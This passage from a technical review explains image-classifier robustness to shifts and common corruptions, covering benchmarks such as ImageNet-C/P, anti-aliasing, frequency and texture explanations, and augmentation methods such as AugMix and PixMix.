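Larger and more accurate networks were generally more stable in 2019. The mFR was 58.0% for ResNet-50, 52.4% for ResNeXt-50 and 43.2% for ResNeXt-101. But the networks rank differently on ImageNet-C. The last two columns below are averages of the published flip rates for each perturbation.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | mFR | Flip rate, four geometric perturbations | Flip rate, other six |
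|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 66.9 | 51 | 77 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 72.8 | 67 | 77 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 58.0 | 50 | 63 |

VGG-19 does worse than ResNet-18 on corrupted images, but its predictions are more stable under small image changes. This advantage comes entirely from translation, rotation, tilt and scaling, where VGG-19 is as stable as the much more accurate ResNet-50. It is no more stable than ResNet-18 under noise, blur, snow and brightness changes.

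Training methods can also improve one kind of robustness without improving the other. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with stability training, which penalises a network for giving different probabilities on a clean image and a noisy copy. The network became slightly more stable (an mFR of 57% against 58%) but did worse on ImageNet-C. Attackers had already broken Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against adversarial patterns, but it still cut the flip probability by 41% on a version of the benchmark with smaller images.

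They also wrote that batch normalization, a layer that rescales the signals inside a network, made VGG-19 less stable. Their other stability measure, which tracks reshuffling among the top five answers, did get worse, but the mFR improved slightly, from 66.9% to 65.1%.

### Why a one-pixel shift changes the answer

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six pretrained networks on shifted versions of 1,000 random ImageNet validation images. In the crop test, they cut a random square from the photograph, resized it to the network's usual input size, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In the embedding test, they shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black background, and moved it by one pixel. They applied the same shift to every image instead of searching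 for a harmful one, as an attacker would.

The top prediction changed in about 5% to 14% of crop tests and 11% to 29% of embedding tests, depending on the network. For two copies of ResNet-50 from different software libraries, it changed in 6% and 14% of crop tests, so how a network is trained matters as well as its architecture.

These results are surprising because convolution treats all positions alike. If the image moves by one pixel, the map of a filter's responses moves by one pixel too. Networks such as ResNet-50 then average each map over all positions before the final layer. The average doesn't depend on where the responses are, so the prediction should not change.

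The problem is subsampling, also called stride, where a layer keeps only every second response to save computation. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) illustrates it with the one-dimensional signal [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1]. Max-pooling, a common way to shrink a map, takes the larger value in each consecutive pair, which gives [0, 1, 0, 1]. If the signal moves by one position, every pair contains a 0 and a 1, so the result is [1, 1, 1, 1]. The outputs sum to 2 and 4, so they still differ after averaging over positions.

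Subsampling does no harm when the responses vary slowly enough. Suppose the response $r(x)$ at every position can be interpolated from the positions $x_i$ that the layer keeps, so that $r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)$ for some interpolating function $B$. Then

$$\sum_x r(x)=\sum_i r(x_i)\sum_x B(x-x_i)=K\sum_i r(x_i),$$

where $K$ is the same for every $x_i$. The total over the kept positions is proportional to the total over all positions, which a shift doesn't change. By the classical sampling theorem, this interpolation is possible only if the layer samples at least twice as often as the fastest variation in the responses. Ordinary networks ignore this condition.

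The effect of subsampling builds up with depth. Azulay and Weiss report that Inception-ResNet-v2 has a combined subsampling factor of 60, so its output is guaranteed to stay the same for only one in $60^2$ (3,600) possible shifts. When they trained classifiers on the early layers of three networks, a one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5% of the time, but changes were more frequent with later layers. In their example images, VGG-16's last feature map was blurry and its total response stayed roughly constant as the object moved, while the sharper maps of the newer networks could lose their response entirely. This may explain VGG-19's stability on the geometric sequences of ImageNet-P, though nobody tested that link directly.

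### Why training on shifted images isn't enough

Training on random crops presents the same photograph in many positions, so a network could learn to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that it does so mainly for images similar to those in its training set. Photographers tend to centre their subject and fill the frame with it. For example, almost all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers are shown in centred close-ups of the face.

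To test this, they varied the size of the embedded photograph. A one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time near the network's usual input size, and about 30% of the time for the newer networks at around 100 pixels. They also measured how closely each test crop resembled its ten nearest training images. The chance of a changed answer was near zero for the most similar crops and near 30% for the least similar, even though every test image came from the same cropping procedure used in training. On CIFAR-10, training with more varied sizes and positions helped mostly within the range of sizes it covered.

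### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's fix adds a blur between the two steps of max-pooling. The network takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then drops every second value. In the example above, a blur with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 gives [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] for the original signal and [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75] for the shifted one. The outputs still differ, but less than before, and both add up to 3. The same blur works with convolutions that skip positions.

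The table gives results for ResNet-50 with three blur filters. Shift consistency is the chance that the model predicts the same class for two random shifts of the same image.

| Filter weights | Gain in shift consistency (points) | Average flip probability on ImageNet-P (%) | mFR | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.92 | 58.0 | 76.4 |
| 1, 1 | 0.8 | 7.71 | 56.3 | 75.2 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1.7 | 7.05 | 51.9 | 73.7 |
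| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 2.1 | 6.90 | 51.2 | 73.4 |

Doubling the network's depth, from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, raised consistency by only 0.6 points. Blurring also raised clean accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is surprising because blurring discards information. Zhang attributes the gain to regularisation, meaning that blurring discourages the network from fitting accidental patterns in the training set.

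The remaining instability is large. Azulay and Weiss retested the networks with the strongest of these filters and found that a one-pixel shift changed the answer about 15% of the time in the embedding test, and up to 20% of the time on untypical crops. They trace this to the nonlinear step after the blur. In their example, a single bright point, blurred and subsampled, gives [0, 4, 4, 0] in one position and [1, 6, 1, 0] in the next. Both add up to 8, but if the next layer sets everything below 5 to zero, the totals become 0 and 6 and no longer match. So blurring guarantees stability in a purely linear system but not in a neural network.

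A network with no subsampling avoids the problem. On CIFAR-10, Azulay and Weiss trained one that was fully stable under shifts and had about the same accuracy, roughly 80%, as a matching network with subsampling. This approach takes too much computation for larger images. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) describes a method that needs less computation, APS, which keeps whichever set of positions holds the larger values. In Zhang's example the choice is between [0, 1, 0, 1] and [1, 1, 1, 1], and APS picks the second whether or not the signal has moved. This gives perfect stability without any blur, but only for circular shifts, where pixels that leave one edge reappear at the other. The guarantee doesn't cover real camera movement, which brings new parts of the scene into the picture.

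### Adjacent video frames

Real video contains small natural changes, such as a turn of the head or a slight change in focus. Azulay and Weiss show a clip of an otter in which a barely visible change of posture sharply lowers a network's score for the correct category.

*Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019) proposes a measure for such cases, called pm-k accuracy (for "plus or minus $k$"). Take a labelled frame $a_i$ from a video, with label $y_i$, and let $\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)$ be the frames up to $k$ before or after it that look similar to it. A classifier scores a point only if it is right on every one of them:

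$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{pm}k}=\frac{\text{number of } i \text{ with } f(b)=y_i \text{ for every } b\in\mathcal{N}_k(a_i)}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled frames. The similarity requirement matters because the object may have left the picture a few frames later.

Unlike the flip rate, pm-k uses the correct label, so a classifier can't score well by being consistently wrong. It is also a worst-case measure. With 20 neighbours per frame, a classifier that misclassifies exactly one neighbour in every set is right on 95% of frames but has a pm-10 accuracy of zero. That may be too harsh for software that combines answers over several frames, which can outvote an occasional mistake, but not for software that acts on each frame.

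### Stability of features in pretrained models

Many current systems build a small classifier on top of a large pretrained model instead of training one from scratch. The pretrained model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the embedding moves when the image changes. It tests four versions of OpenAI's CLIP and two of Meta's DINOv2, both general-purpose image models, under nine kinds of change.

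Let $f(P(x,k))$ be the embedding of image $x$ after change $P$ at strength $k$, scaled to length 1, and let $\mathbb{K}$ be the range of strengths. The first measure uses the least similar pair:

$$\mathcal{R}_{cs}=\frac{1-\min_{k_1,k_2\in\mathbb{K}}\cos\left(f(P(x,k_1)),f(P(x,k_2))\right)}{2}.$$

The second measure, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings. Both measures run from 0 (the embedding never moves) to 1. They differ when embeddings spread out in several directions. For example, three embeddings spaced evenly around a circle give 0.75 on the first measure and 1 on the second.

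CLIP's vision transformers were more stable than its convolutional networks of similar size on all nine changes. Larger CLIP models were mostly less stable than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one. Neither family was better overall. For models of the same size and architecture, the average radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, but under defocus blur it was 0.146 and 0.108.

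Liu, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models generally lack robustness, but the radii alone don't show this. If all embeddings of an image fit in a ball of radius 0.084, any two of them have a cosine similarity of at least $1-2(0.084)^2$, or 0.986, so they are nearly identical. Whether a change this small alters the prediction depends on how close the image is to the boundary between two categories.

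Accuracy is the better evidence. A CLIP classifier with 68.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs lost 9.4 percentage points under glass blur, 8.3 under defocus blur and 1.1 under contrast changes. Across the nine changes, the correlation between average radius and average accuracy loss was at least 0.89 on two datasets. These changes are larger than those in ImageNet-P. The defocus disk has a radius of up to 5 pixels, compared with 3 pixels in ImageNet-C's mildest setting, so the study measures something between stability and corruption robustness.

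Their attempt to improve stability illustrates the "teapot" problem. They fine-tuned CLIP to give an image and its JPEG-compressed copy similar embeddings, with a second objective that kept embeddings of clean images near their original values. With both objectives, the radius fell to 0.06 and accuracy barely changed, at 68.0%. Without the second objective, the radius fell to 0.01, indicating greater stability, but accuracy fell to 0.16%, close to random guessing among 1,000 categories.

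### What paired evaluation adds

Accuracy and flip rate each leave out some information. A paired evaluation records the model's answers to the clean and changed versions of each image side by side. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these pairs into five groups. The table applies the groups to two hypothetical models, each tested on 1,000 images.

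| Group | Clean image | Changed image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained correctness | Right | Right | 780 | 700 |
| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Correction | Wrong | Right | 0 | 80 |
| Persistent error | Wrong | Same wrong answer | 190 | 60 |
| Changed error | Wrong | Different wrong answer | 10 | 60 |

Models A and B both have 80% accuracy on clean images and 78% on changed ones, but model A changes its answer on 3% of images and model B on 24%. Accuracy falls by the number of harmful flips (right to wrong) minus the number of corrections (wrong to right), so model B's 80 corrections offset most of its 100 harmful flips. The flip probability would reveal the difference between the models, but it gives equal weight to harmful flips, corrections and changes from one wrong answer to another.

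The five counts can still miss changes in confidence. Many systems accept an answer only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and pass the rest to a person. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the threshold is 0.8 and the model is right about two clean images, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6. After a small change, it is right about one with confidence 0.6 and wrong about the other with confidence 0.8. If the first image stays correct, the system no longer accepts the right answer for it. If the first image fails, the system accepts a wrong answer in place of a right one, which is usually much worse. The five counts are the same in both cases, so only the image-by-image records can show which happened.

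Such records can also help decide which images to photograph again in a physical test. Wei and colleagues applied 18 synthetic corruptions to each image. They then ranked the images that a model classified correctly when clean by the model's average probability for the right category under corruption, and compared this ranking with the model's failures on photographs of the same images taken from a screen or a print. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the fifth of the images with the lowest average probability contained 67% of the failures on mildly degraded screen photographs and 45% on mildly degraded prints. When the images were ranked by the model's confidence on the clean image instead, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%.

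The gain comes from the scores of individual images. When Wei and colleagues gave each image the score of another image from the same category, the ranking's performance fell most of the way to chance. The ranking also performed close to chance on the most degraded prints, where most images fail. The study is a preprint, and its physical tests drew on 500 images. Wei and colleagues first explored the ranking on the same images they used to evaluate it, but the gains on mild conditions held when they swapped the development and evaluation halves.

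## Why do corruptions cause misclassification?

Training a network only on clean photographs does not necessarily teach it to recognise foggy ones. Training reduces error on the training images, so the network can rely on any pattern that predicts their labels, including one that slight noise or blur destroys. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, call this perhaps the simplest explanation of the problem. They give the example of handwritten digits in which the position of a single pixel encodes the label. A network trained on these digits does badly when that pixel is removed.

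The idea that corruptions disrupt patterns a network relies on is hard to disagree with, but it doesn't predict which corruptions will do the most harm or which changes to training will help. More specific explanations identify the fragile pattern, and researchers can test them by changing how much a network uses it.

### Coarse and fine components

The Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns that add up to the original. Each wave's frequency is how rapidly it alternates between light and dark across the image. Low frequencies carry the coarse layout, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry fine detail, such as fur and sharp edges.

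Networks can classify images using only their low frequencies or only their high frequencies. Yin and colleagues kept only the low frequencies of ImageNet photographs, which left them looking like globs of colour, but a network trained and tested on these images was still right more than 30% of the time. A network given only high frequencies, which people could barely see, was right more than 50% of the time.

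The Fourier transform of the difference $c(x)-x$ between the corrupted and clean image shows which frequencies a corruption $c$ changes. Natural images are strongest at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so the noise mostly swamps the fine detail, which is at high frequencies. Many of the blurs remove fine detail. Fog and contrast changes act mainly on low frequencies.

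They then mapped each network's sensitivity by adding one wave at a time:

$$\tilde{x}_{i,j}=x+r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave of a single frequency and direction, scaled to length 1. The factor $v$ sets its strength, and $r$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Plotting the error rate for each $(i,j)$ gives a heat map. A network trained normally on CIFAR-10 made many mistakes at all but the lowest frequencies. One trained with Gaussian noise made far fewer mistakes at high frequencies and somewhat more at the lowest. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

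### What noise training gains and loses

Noise in the training images makes fine detail less reliable for classification, so the network learns to rely more on coarse structure. This should improve accuracy on corruptions that damage fine detail and reduce it on those that alter coarse structure. The table shows Yin and colleagues' accuracies in per cent, averaged over five severities, for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They applied the ImageNet corruptions in memory.

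| Test images | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, normal training | ImageNet, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 92.3 | 42.9 | 68.2 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.5 | 41.9 | 52.2 |
| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 83.7 | 50.2 | 52.9 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 71.9 | 57.2 | 47.4 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 57.0 | 44.5 | 35.8 |

The explanation fits the noise and fog results well, but the blur results less well. Accuracy improved a great deal on glass blur and hardly changed on defocus blur, while accuracy on CIFAR-10 with motion blur fell from 80.8% to 77.2%.

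The trade-off can have a small or large effect on an average, depending on the score. On CIFAR-10-C, noise training raised average accuracy from 77.3% to 82.9%, but the mCE, with the normally trained network as the reference, fell only from 100 to 98 because the error on fog nearly tripled from a low starting point.

Ford and colleagues had already reported that noise training lowers accuracy on fog and contrast, so these results were partly known before the explanation. Changing the frequencies directly is a better test. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network with a filter at its input that removes the very lowest frequencies. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 64.6% on fog and from 44.5% to 49.1% on contrast, and fell from 44.9% to 39.8% on Gaussian noise, the reverse of what noise training does. On CIFAR-10 a similar filter lowered accuracy on every corruption, but much less on fog than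 on noise.

They also trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", a random additive noise whose average strength matches that of fog at each frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on simulated fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at severity 1 and from 74.3% to 46.3% at severity 5. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images have most of their content at low frequencies.

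A simpler reason may be that fog subtracts a faded copy of the image from the original. The fog program blends the image with a cloud pattern $m$ at strength $a$, which changes a pixel $x$ by $a(m-x)/(1+a)$. The $m$ term adds the cloud, and the $-x$ term subtracts the faded copy. Random noise doesn't subtract the image, even if it matches the strength of the fog's change at every frequency. Fog and low contrast also shift the average signal levels inside the network, which causes errors separately and can be addressed by adaptation after deployment.

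Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, tested the related idea that a network should see coarse structure first. Babies begin with blurry vision, so the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on heavily blurred CIFAR-10 images for 13 epochs (passes through the training set), on less blurred ones for 27, and mostly on sharp ones for the remaining 160. Average error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 25.0% to 18.8%, while clean error rose from 5.2% to 6.9%. Accuracy improved on noise, snow and frost but fell on brightness and contrast, much as the frequency explanation predicts. The gains on blur are weaker evidence, because the training blur resembles some of the test blurs.

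The order of the images mattered much less than the paper's title suggests, and most of the benefit seems to come from ordinary blur augmentation. Raj and colleagues kept mixing in blurred images so that the network wouldn't forget them, and by their formula a fifth of the images in the last 160 epochs were still blurred. In a separate comparison, blurring a random fifth of the images throughout training gave an error of 18.0% on corrupted images, compared with 17.6% for the full schedule, but its error on clean images was lower. The schedule without any mixing had an error of 23.5% on corrupted images, only slightly better than normal training at 24.6%.

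The frequencies to which a neural network is sensitive also vary with its dataset, training method and architecture. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) found this using the input gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each pixel. Changing these sensitivities during training improved accuracy on robustness tests.

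### Texture and patches

A closely related explanation is that networks rely too much on texture. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues argued in 2019 that ImageNet networks recognise objects mainly by surface patterns such as fur, while people rely on shape, and noise or blur easily spoils a surface pattern. If so, networks that rely more on shape should cope better with corruption. But in 2021 Mummadi and colleagues found an augmentation method that made a network rely more on shape without making it more robust to common corruptions.

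Vision transformers have their own fragile cue, the content of individual patches. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) altered images patch by patch, for example by shuffling the patches or rotating each one. People can rarely tell what the resulting images show, but transformers often still gave the original category, sometimes with high confidence. Individual patches evidently contain enough information to identify many objects without the overall arrangement.

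A transformer trained only on images with shuffled patches reached 79.1% accuracy on intact ImageNet images, about 5 points below the same model trained normally. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects, it scored 17 points below the normal model, a loss of close to half that model's accuracy. This is good evidence that patch-level cues transfer badly, though turning a photo into a cartoon is a different kind of change from corrupting it.

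Their remedy gives a more direct test on corruptions. During training they added patch-altered images and penalised the network for confidently naming an object in them. This adds a second term to the usual cost,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{neg}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{neg}}$ is lowest when the network gives every category the same probability for an altered image, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With rotated patches, accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 50.8% to 52.4% for one transformer, and clean accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.2%. The prediction came true, but the effect is small. Either patch-level cues cause only a little of the damage or the penalty removes only a little of the network's dependence on them.

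### Do these biases explain robustness in general?

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested several of these explanations on 48 ResNet-50s, all trained only on ImageNet but with different methods, including augmentation, stylised images and adversarial training (training on attack patterns). Earlier comparisons often mixed architectures, so a correlation could have come from the architecture instead of the bias.

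Some test pictures combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the skin of a clock. Shape bias is the share of correct answers on these pictures that follow the shape. People average 0.96, while the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.21. Low-frequency and high-frequency bias are accuracy on filtered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. The critical band is the range of frequencies in which added noise disrupts recognition, and it is wider for networks than for people.

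None of these biases explained performance across all the kinds of test they used. For corruptions the results were as follows:

- Shape bias had no consistent relation to robustness.
- Low-frequency bias had no meaningful correlation with robustness across all 48 networks, and a moderate one among those without adversarial training.
- High-frequency bias went with *better* robustness, though the gains levelled off and the most extreme network recognised only about 9% of images from high frequencies alone.
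- A narrower critical band went with better robustness, with many exceptions.

Shape bias and low-frequency bias are different properties, although researchers often treat them as the same. A network trained on stylised images had a shape bias of 0.81 but a lower low-frequency bias than the standard network, 0.56 against 0.63.

These results rule out the simple version of the frequency explanation, in which a network gets more robust the more it depends on low frequencies. Adversarial training strongly increases that dependence, but the most heavily adversarially trained network in one series scored 30.7% on ImageNet-C, against 40.9% for the version trained without attacks. Yin and colleagues tested a more specific version, in which depending on low frequencies helps with some corruptions, such as noise, and hurts with others, such as fog. Gavrikov and Keuper averaged over all the corruptions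 and a set of naturally difficult photographs, so a gain on noise and a loss on fog could cancel out. Their results are therefore strong evidence against shape bias as a general explanation, but much weaker evidence against the trade-off between noise and fog.

### Stable and unstable features

Instead of naming a visual pattern, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, looked for the parts of the network that corruption disturbs. They call the computation that leads from the image to one unit a pathway. For a pathway $P$ and a corruption $h$, they measure

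$$D=\frac{\lVert P(x)-P(h(x))\rVert}{\lVert x-h(x)\rVert},$$

the change in the unit's output divided by the change in the image. A pathway is robust if the average of $D$ is below some threshold $\gamma$.

In a ResNet-18 trained on clean images, the share of robust features shrank with depth under both Gaussian noise and fog. This result alone explains little about why the network misclassifies, since a network that fails on foggy images must have features that fog changes. The definition of a robust feature also has the same "teapot" weakness as perturbation robustness, because a unit that gives the same output for every image counts as perfectly robust.

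In their next experiment, they ranked the pathways in the network's first stage by $D$, switched off either the more robust or the less robust half, and fitted a new final layer on clean images. Networks that kept the robust half had a smaller gap between clean and corrupted accuracy across 15 corruptions. However, the gap can also shrink because clean accuracy falls, so accuracy on the corrupted images is the more useful measure.

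That figure comes from a training method built on this finding. During the first few epochs, the method keeps the most stable first-stage filters and replaces the rest with flipped, transposed or otherwise rearranged copies of them. Training a ResNet-50 this way lowered its mCE from 76.7 to 72.4, but also lowered its clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. On ImageNet-C-bar, whose corruptions look unlike the originals, its mCE improved by only 1.2 points. The benefit was also smaller for transformers. On a 100-category version of ImageNet-C, a small vision transformer barely changed (76.2 to 76.1) and another transformer-based model got slightly worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the loss of clean accuracy and say that larger models still need testing.

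### Does ordinary training destroy robustness?

The same group proposed another cause in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026). They compared a ResNet-18's internal features for clean and corrupted copies of the same images throughout training. In the early layers, the two sets of features were most similar near the start and became less similar as training continued, while the deeper layers showed no such decline. They argue that the early layers develop robust features within the first epochs and gradually lose them through further training on clean images.

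This implies that protecting the early layers should help. In a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs, freezing the early layers after a few epochs raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%. Training for a while, then resetting the early layers to their earlier weights and updating them very slowly, raised it from the same baseline to 43.1%.

The prediction held, but one of the researchers' own checks casts doubt on their explanation. When they froze the early layers of a ResNet-18 at different points between epoch 0 and epoch 40, robustness declined slightly the later they froze them. Layers frozen at epoch 0 keep their random starting weights, so they have learned nothing. Resetting the layers to epoch 0 also beat normal training. Training on clean images therefore does seem to make the early layers more fragile, but the gains in robustness don't depend on a robust state that emerges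 during early training.

Frequency may again be the explanation. The networks with protected early layers made fewer errors mainly on waves of middle and high frequency, where noise training also helps. If the method works this way, its gains should be largest on noise and small or absent on fog and contrast.

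## How much does data augmentation help?

Training a ResNet-50 on randomly altered copies of ImageNet photographs lowers its mCE from 76.7 to between 51 and 69, depending on the alterations. ImageNet-C's rules forbid training on its 15 test corruptions. A network trained on a single distortion may also learn to handle only that one, as Geirhos and colleagues found with salt-and-pepper noise. The methods below therefore vary the training images enough that the network can't memorise any particular alteration, while keeping the object recognisable.

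### AugMix step by step

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, build altered images from simple operations such as rotating, shifting, posterising (using fewer shades) and solarising (inverting the bright pixels). For each training image $x$, the method works as follows:

1. Draw three chains of operations. Each chain applies one to three randomly chosen operations to $x$, one after another and at random strengths.
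2. Average the three results with random weights $w_1,w_2,w_3$ that add up to 1.
3. Blend this average with the original image in a random proportion $m$.

$$x_{\mathrm{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\mathrm{chain}_i(x)$$

By default, $m$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so on average the original gets half the weight in the final image. A single long chain of operations can distort an image beyond recognition, but mixing several short chains adds variety while staying closer to the original.

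AugMix makes two such copies of each image and penalises the network if its predictions for the three versions disagree. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the predicted probabilities for the original and the two copies, let $M$ be their average, and let $y$ be the correct label. The training cost is

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0,y)+\lambda\cdot\frac13\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_0\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big).$$

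The first term is the usual classification loss, applied only to the clean image. The second is $\lambda$ times the Jensen-Shannon divergence, in which $\mathrm{KL}[p\|M]=\sum_k p_k\ln(p_k/M_k)$ measures how far $p$ is from $M$ over the categories $k$.

In an invented example with two categories, the network gives probabilities (0.9, 0.1) for both the clean image and one copy, but (0.3, 0.7) for the other copy. $M$ is (0.7, 0.3), and the divergence is (0.116 + 0.116 + 0.339)/3, or 0.19. It would be zero if all three predictions were identical. For three predictions it can't exceed $\ln 3$, about 1.10, which limits the influence of a badly distorted copy. A network that made the same prediction for every image would also have zero divergence, so training still needs the classification term.

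In later comparisons, AugMix lowers a ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 65.3 and raises its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 77.5%. The original paper reports a drop in mCE from 80.6 to 68.4, a reduction of about 15% in both cases. AugMix also makes predictions more stable, cutting the mFR on ImageNet-P from 57.2% to 37.4%.

Hendrycks and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with parts of the method removed to see which ones matter. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with a single random chain of augmentations per image, 13.1% with several chains mixed together, and 11.2% with the consistency penalty added. Most of the improvement therefore came from varying the augmentations.

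Augmentation may also help more when it produces some images close to the originals. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reports that every augmentation that did so beat standard training in overall robustness, while StyleAug, which produced no such images, brought no gain. StyleAug is only one case, though, and it may have failed for another reason.

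AugMix leaves out operations that overlap with the test corruptions, such as contrast and brightness changes, and uses no noise or blur. The separation isn't perfect, because AugMix's posterised images look similar to ones with JPEG damage, as Rusak and colleagues point out.

### Training with noise

Gaussian noise is a much simpler augmentation. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on batches in which half the images were clean and half were noisy. The results depended heavily on the strength of the noise. The best standard deviation was about 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, which is stronger than the harshest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C (0.38). Training on the five strengths that ImageNet-C uses gave higher accuracy on noise than this single strength did, but lower accuracy on the 12 other corruptions (45.2% against 47.1%).

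These details may explain why Ford and colleagues found only a small benefit. They trained from scratch, added noise to every image and drew its strength at random. Rusak and colleagues also got worse results when they trained from scratch than when they fine-tuned.

Their second method, Adversarial Noise Training (ANT), replaces Gaussian noise with noise that a small generator network learns to produce. The generator tries to raise the classifier's error while the classifier tries to lower it:

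$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\right],\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\epsilon.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights, $\phi$ for the generator's, and $\epsilon$ for the fixed size of the noise. The generator draws the noise for each pixel independently, so it can't tailor the noise to a particular image as an attacker would. This restriction seems important, because ordinary adversarial training lowered a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 29.1%, and its accuracy on fog from 45.8% to 5.8%.

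A classifier can also lose its robustness to earlier kinds of noise as it learns to resist the latest. Rusak and colleagues therefore kept old generators and drew some of the training noise from them. Without this step, accuracy on ImageNet-C fell by about two points. ANT reached an mCE of 62, compared with 64 for training with Gaussian noise.

### Paintings and damaged networks

Stylized-ImageNet is based on the idea that networks rely too much on texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and its top prediction was "Indian elephant". Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of a painting, which replaces the original texture but leaves the shape mostly intact. A ResNet-50 trained on a mixture of ordinary and stylised photographs has an mCE of 69.3.

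*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepAugment, which passes each photograph through a network that outputs another image. One such network compresses and reconstructs pictures, and another increases their resolution. DeepAugment damages the networks at random as they run, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs, so the output is distorted but recognisable. The classifier trains on the clean photographs and both sets of distorted ones. The mCE is 60.4 with both networks, 64.0 with the resolution network alone and 67.0 with the compression network alone.

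Training the networks may not matter much. A variant with random, untrained networks had an error of 57.6% on the renditions in ImageNet-R, compared with 57.8% for the original.

### Fractals and random transformations

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, mix training images with pictures from a collection of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are images that strongly activate units in a neural network. They argue that these pictures have an organised structure that random noise lacks. PixMix starts with the photograph or an altered copy of it, then adds or multiplies in up to four more pictures, each either another altered copy or one from the collection.

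The table gives average error in per cent on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| AugMix without the consistency penalty | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| PixMix | 9.5 | 30.5 |

PixMix beats AugMix by 2.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.9 on CIFAR-100-C, but that comparison left out AugMix's consistency penalty because the penalty needs at least three times as much memory per batch. In AugMix's own tests, the penalty improved results by 1.9 and 3.9 points respectively, so the complete method might have come close to PixMix while using more memory.

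Modas, Rade and colleagues (2021), in *PRIME*, keep the general structure of AugMix but replace its hand-picked operations with three random transformations:

$$\omega(x)=x+x*\omega',\qquad \tau(x)(r)=x(r+\tau'(r)),\qquad \gamma(x)=x+\sum_n\beta_n\sin(\pi n x).$$

The first adds a randomly filtered copy of the image ($*$ means filtering, or convolution). The second shifts the pixel at position $r$ by a small random distance $\tau'(r)$ that varies smoothly across the image, and the third remaps the colours with a random wavy function. The random parameters follow the maximum-entropy distribution, which is the least predictable one possible for a given typical strength and degree of smoothness. Modas and colleagues set the strength limits by eye, choosing the strongest distortion that left the object recognisable, so the method still involves some human judgement.

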